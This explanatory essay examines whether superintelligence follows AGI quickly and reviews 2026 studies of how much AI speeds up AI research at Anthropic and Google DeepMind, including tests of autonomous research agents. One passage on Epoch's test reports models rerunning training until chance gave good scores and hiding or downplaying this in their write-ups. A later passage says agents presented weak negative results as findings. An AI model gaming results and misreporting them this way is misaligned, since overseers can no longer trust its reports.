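How soon superintelligence follows AGI also depends on when one considers AGI to have arrived. Suppose an AI has ten abilities. A different one reaches human level each year from year 1 to year 10, and each takes two more years to go far beyond human level. If superintelligence means being far beyond people in at least nine of the ten, it arrives in year 11.

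| What counts as AGI | Year of AGI | Wait for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities present, at any level | 0 | 11 years |
| Half of them at human level | 5 | 6 years |
| All of them at human level | 10 | 1 year |

The machine develops the same way in all three rows. Under the strictest definition, eight of its abilities are far beyond human level when it becomes AGI, so the step from AGI to superintelligence looks like an explosion even though progress has not accelerated.

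If AGI came with the first large language models, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas believes, then the claim that superintelligence follows within months of AGI is false. At the end of 2026, at least four years after those first models, the best models still couldn't do ordinary tasks at Epoch AI to the standard expected of an employee.

The claim that superintelligence follows soon after AGI is much easier to believe if AGI requires a system's weakest ability to reach human level. Models were already solving famous problems in mathematics in 2026, while their long-term memory and their judgment of their own work remained poor. By the time those weaknesses are gone, the strongest abilities will probably be even further ahead. Little would then separate AGI from superintelligence, unless an ability that had just reached human level stayed there for a long time. That could happen if improving the ability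 depended on slow experience in the outside world.

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, which leaves no step between the two. The pioneers of the term always expected machines to keep improving, and Ben Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". He is right that nothing special needs to happen at that level. But definitions account for only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, using the same definition and the same data, can still reach very different conclusions.

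An intelligence explosion would begin when AI became good enough at AI research, and no definition of AGI determines when that would happen. Chalmers noted that a system well below human level overall could start the process if it could improve itself. A system could also match an ordinary adult in everything and still be no use for AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that hands a growing share of its AI development to its own models, although full self-improvement has not arrived and, in the paper's words, "is not inevitable".

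## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that delegating AI development to its models was "speeding up our work", it could have meant several things. People often confuse four quantities:

- *The share of code that AI writes.* It can approach 100% without research going any faster, if people spend the time they save on checking the code.
- *The time saved per task.* This is how much sooner someone finishes a particular job, such as setting up an experiment.
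- *The speed-up of research as a whole.* This also takes in the work that AI doesn't help with.
- *The speed-up of capability growth.* This is how much faster the models themselves improve.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Coding and analysis take 60 of them, while choosing questions, waiting for training runs and deciding what the results mean take the other 40. If AI halves the time needed for coding and analysis, the project takes 30 + 40 = 70 days. Coding and analysis are then twice as fast, but the whole project is only about 1.4 times as fast (100 ÷ 70). Even if AI did all the coding and analysis instantly, the project would still take 40 days, which is 2.5 times as fast as before.

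Capability growth would speed up even less, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. If research and computing power each account for half of the growth, and only research speeds up, to 1.4 times its previous pace, capabilities would grow (1.4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.2 times as fast.

### One script and a Slack poll

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial of time saved per task. Participants had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as Opus 4.6 users did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

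Random assignment matters because better programmers might otherwise have chosen the newer model. But the trial compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The task also had a single number to improve, which suits language models.

Researchers' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

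### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure capability growth at one company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

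Most of the team at METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

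That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed difficulty of the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

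Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, the data do not fit a single jump with the first Mythos model and no change in the rate afterwards. The public models alone could suggest that pattern. A jump followed by a smaller acceleration is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the points well.

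Together, these figures make some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but its size is very uncertain. METR doesn't seem to have found what it hoped or expected to find, since Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably contributed a large part of it in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic's models improved twice as fast as before with AI's help, and would have improved about 1.2 times as fast without it.

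Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much to credit to AI. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

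The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024. The best scores on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. Nobody credited AI assistants with the 2024 change, because they weren't yet good enough to cause it.

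This would help explain why METR's estimate falls when it includes other companies, and it fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. But it doesn't explain METR's judgment that AI is the main reason progress was still fast a year later. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that judgment, so outsiders can't easily choose between the two explanations.

If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

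1. Training compute grew no faster than before, so improvements in software must account for the whole acceleration. If software and computing power each used to supply half of capability growth, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra puts the increase at two to three times, which allows for other assumptions.
2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, tripling software progress without faster growth in computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times.
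3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for October is ten times.

She notes that this is close to the figure of 12 times from the Slack polls. The agreement only weakly supports either number, because one comes from a deliberately simple model and the other from emoji votes by staff. The result also depends heavily on METR's estimate. If capability growth was only 1.3 times as fast as before, the first two steps imply 1.6 times the software progress and about 2.6 times the labour.

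### What Anthropic redacted

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR could disclose whether redactions affected its findings. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It told METR it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the disagreement.

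The main findings therefore depend unusually heavily on METR's judgment. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

Evidence that Anthropic was speeding up could both help and embarrass the company. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster progress. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

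### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the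 July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In its amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because it counts an expected doubling the same as an observed one. The statement is partly a forecast, so it is not a second measurement that confirms METR's.

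### Google's steady line

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. According to Decrypt (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, although its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google DeepMind credited that score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

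Google's figures show why the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of acceleration. AI may still have supplied some of the extra effort needed to keep progress steady as ideas get harder to find.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). His remark doesn't necessarily contradict the index, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster over the year. But it is hard to reconcile with the explanation Google DeepMind gave a month earlier for Argon's score. The index is better evidence than the interview, which gave an executive's opinion of the cause rather than a measurement.

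### Research without a human in charge

METR and Google studied companies in which people still direct the research. Two other studies asked whether AI could do research by itself.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The test was based on a recent paper that neither model had seen, which introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

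At first Sol's method seemed to achieve 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared results after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. A person would have to check every result from a model that does this, which would use up much of the time the model saved.

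Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the human method in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding that method, but neither model matched the original result. Fable 5 also fell short of it when Epoch gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble making a known idea work, in addition to any trouble coming up with it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research questions that have no single score to improve. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

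The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

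Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew that AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The research team included Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued that AI would spread slowly. But bias alone probably doesn't explain scores this low, and a repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software reproduced nearly all the same failures.

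### How all of this can be true

AI can greatly speed up a laboratory even if it is a poor researcher by itself. At Anthropic, people choose the questions and throw out bad results, and models help them try more ideas. Epoch and Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without people in those roles, and the agents failed largely at choosing questions and judging results. In the earlier example, AI has become very good at the 60 days of coding and analysis but not at much of the work in the other 40 days.

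The studies also tested different models. Opus 4.8, Sol and Fable 5 were public by the summer, but Anthropic's staff had stronger unreleased models by October. Google may get less help from its models than Anthropic does, or may have made its big gain from reasoning training at a different time. Findings about well-specified tasks also don't show how fast models are improving at open-ended tasks, where they remain weak.

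The growth model assumes that better software adds to research effort, and METR's findings support this, at least at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks this part of the loop is much stronger than he previously thought. He has changed his view of the computing-power objection only slightly. He argues that a doubling of progress rules out the strictest versions of the objection, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

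That conclusion holds only if METR's central estimate is roughly right. Under Forethought's strictest limit, research could go at most twice as fast. If software progress at Anthropic has sped up by a factor of 2.5 or three, it has already passed that limit, but if capability growth is only 1.3 times the old rate, it hasn't. The model also includes a stage at which AI does all the research, and the studies by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues are good evidence that the AI systems they tested had not reached it.

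None of the findings shows that each doubling will take less time than the last, which an intelligence explosion requires. If progress that used to take a year now takes six months, and continues to take six months, it is faster but isn't accelerating. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is some reason to expect more acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the details here too.

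### What to look for in 2027

If Anthropic's rate rose again, to perhaps three or four times the old one, while training compute kept growing at its usual pace, that would strongly favour those who expect an explosion. It would also count against nostalgebraist's explanation, because late reasoning training should raise the rate only once. Similar increases at Google and OpenAI would make it unlikely that the cause is peculiar to Anthropic's models. If Anthropic's rate instead stays near double or falls back, and Google's index keeps rising steadily, the sceptics will have the better case.

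These trends will be harder to interpret than they were in 2026. Anthropic's models already score so well on many of the benchmarks in its index that they have little room to improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that public models' research abilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR's randomised method could help if it were applied to whole research projects instead of a single script and included a group working without AI.

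Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. If the original authors start accepting the results, or a model invents a training method as good as one it has never seen, AI will have begun to do the part of research that people still do. If capabilities grow faster while agents keep failing such tests, AI will be a very powerful assistant, and the speed of research will increasingly depend on how quickly people can choose what to try and check the results.
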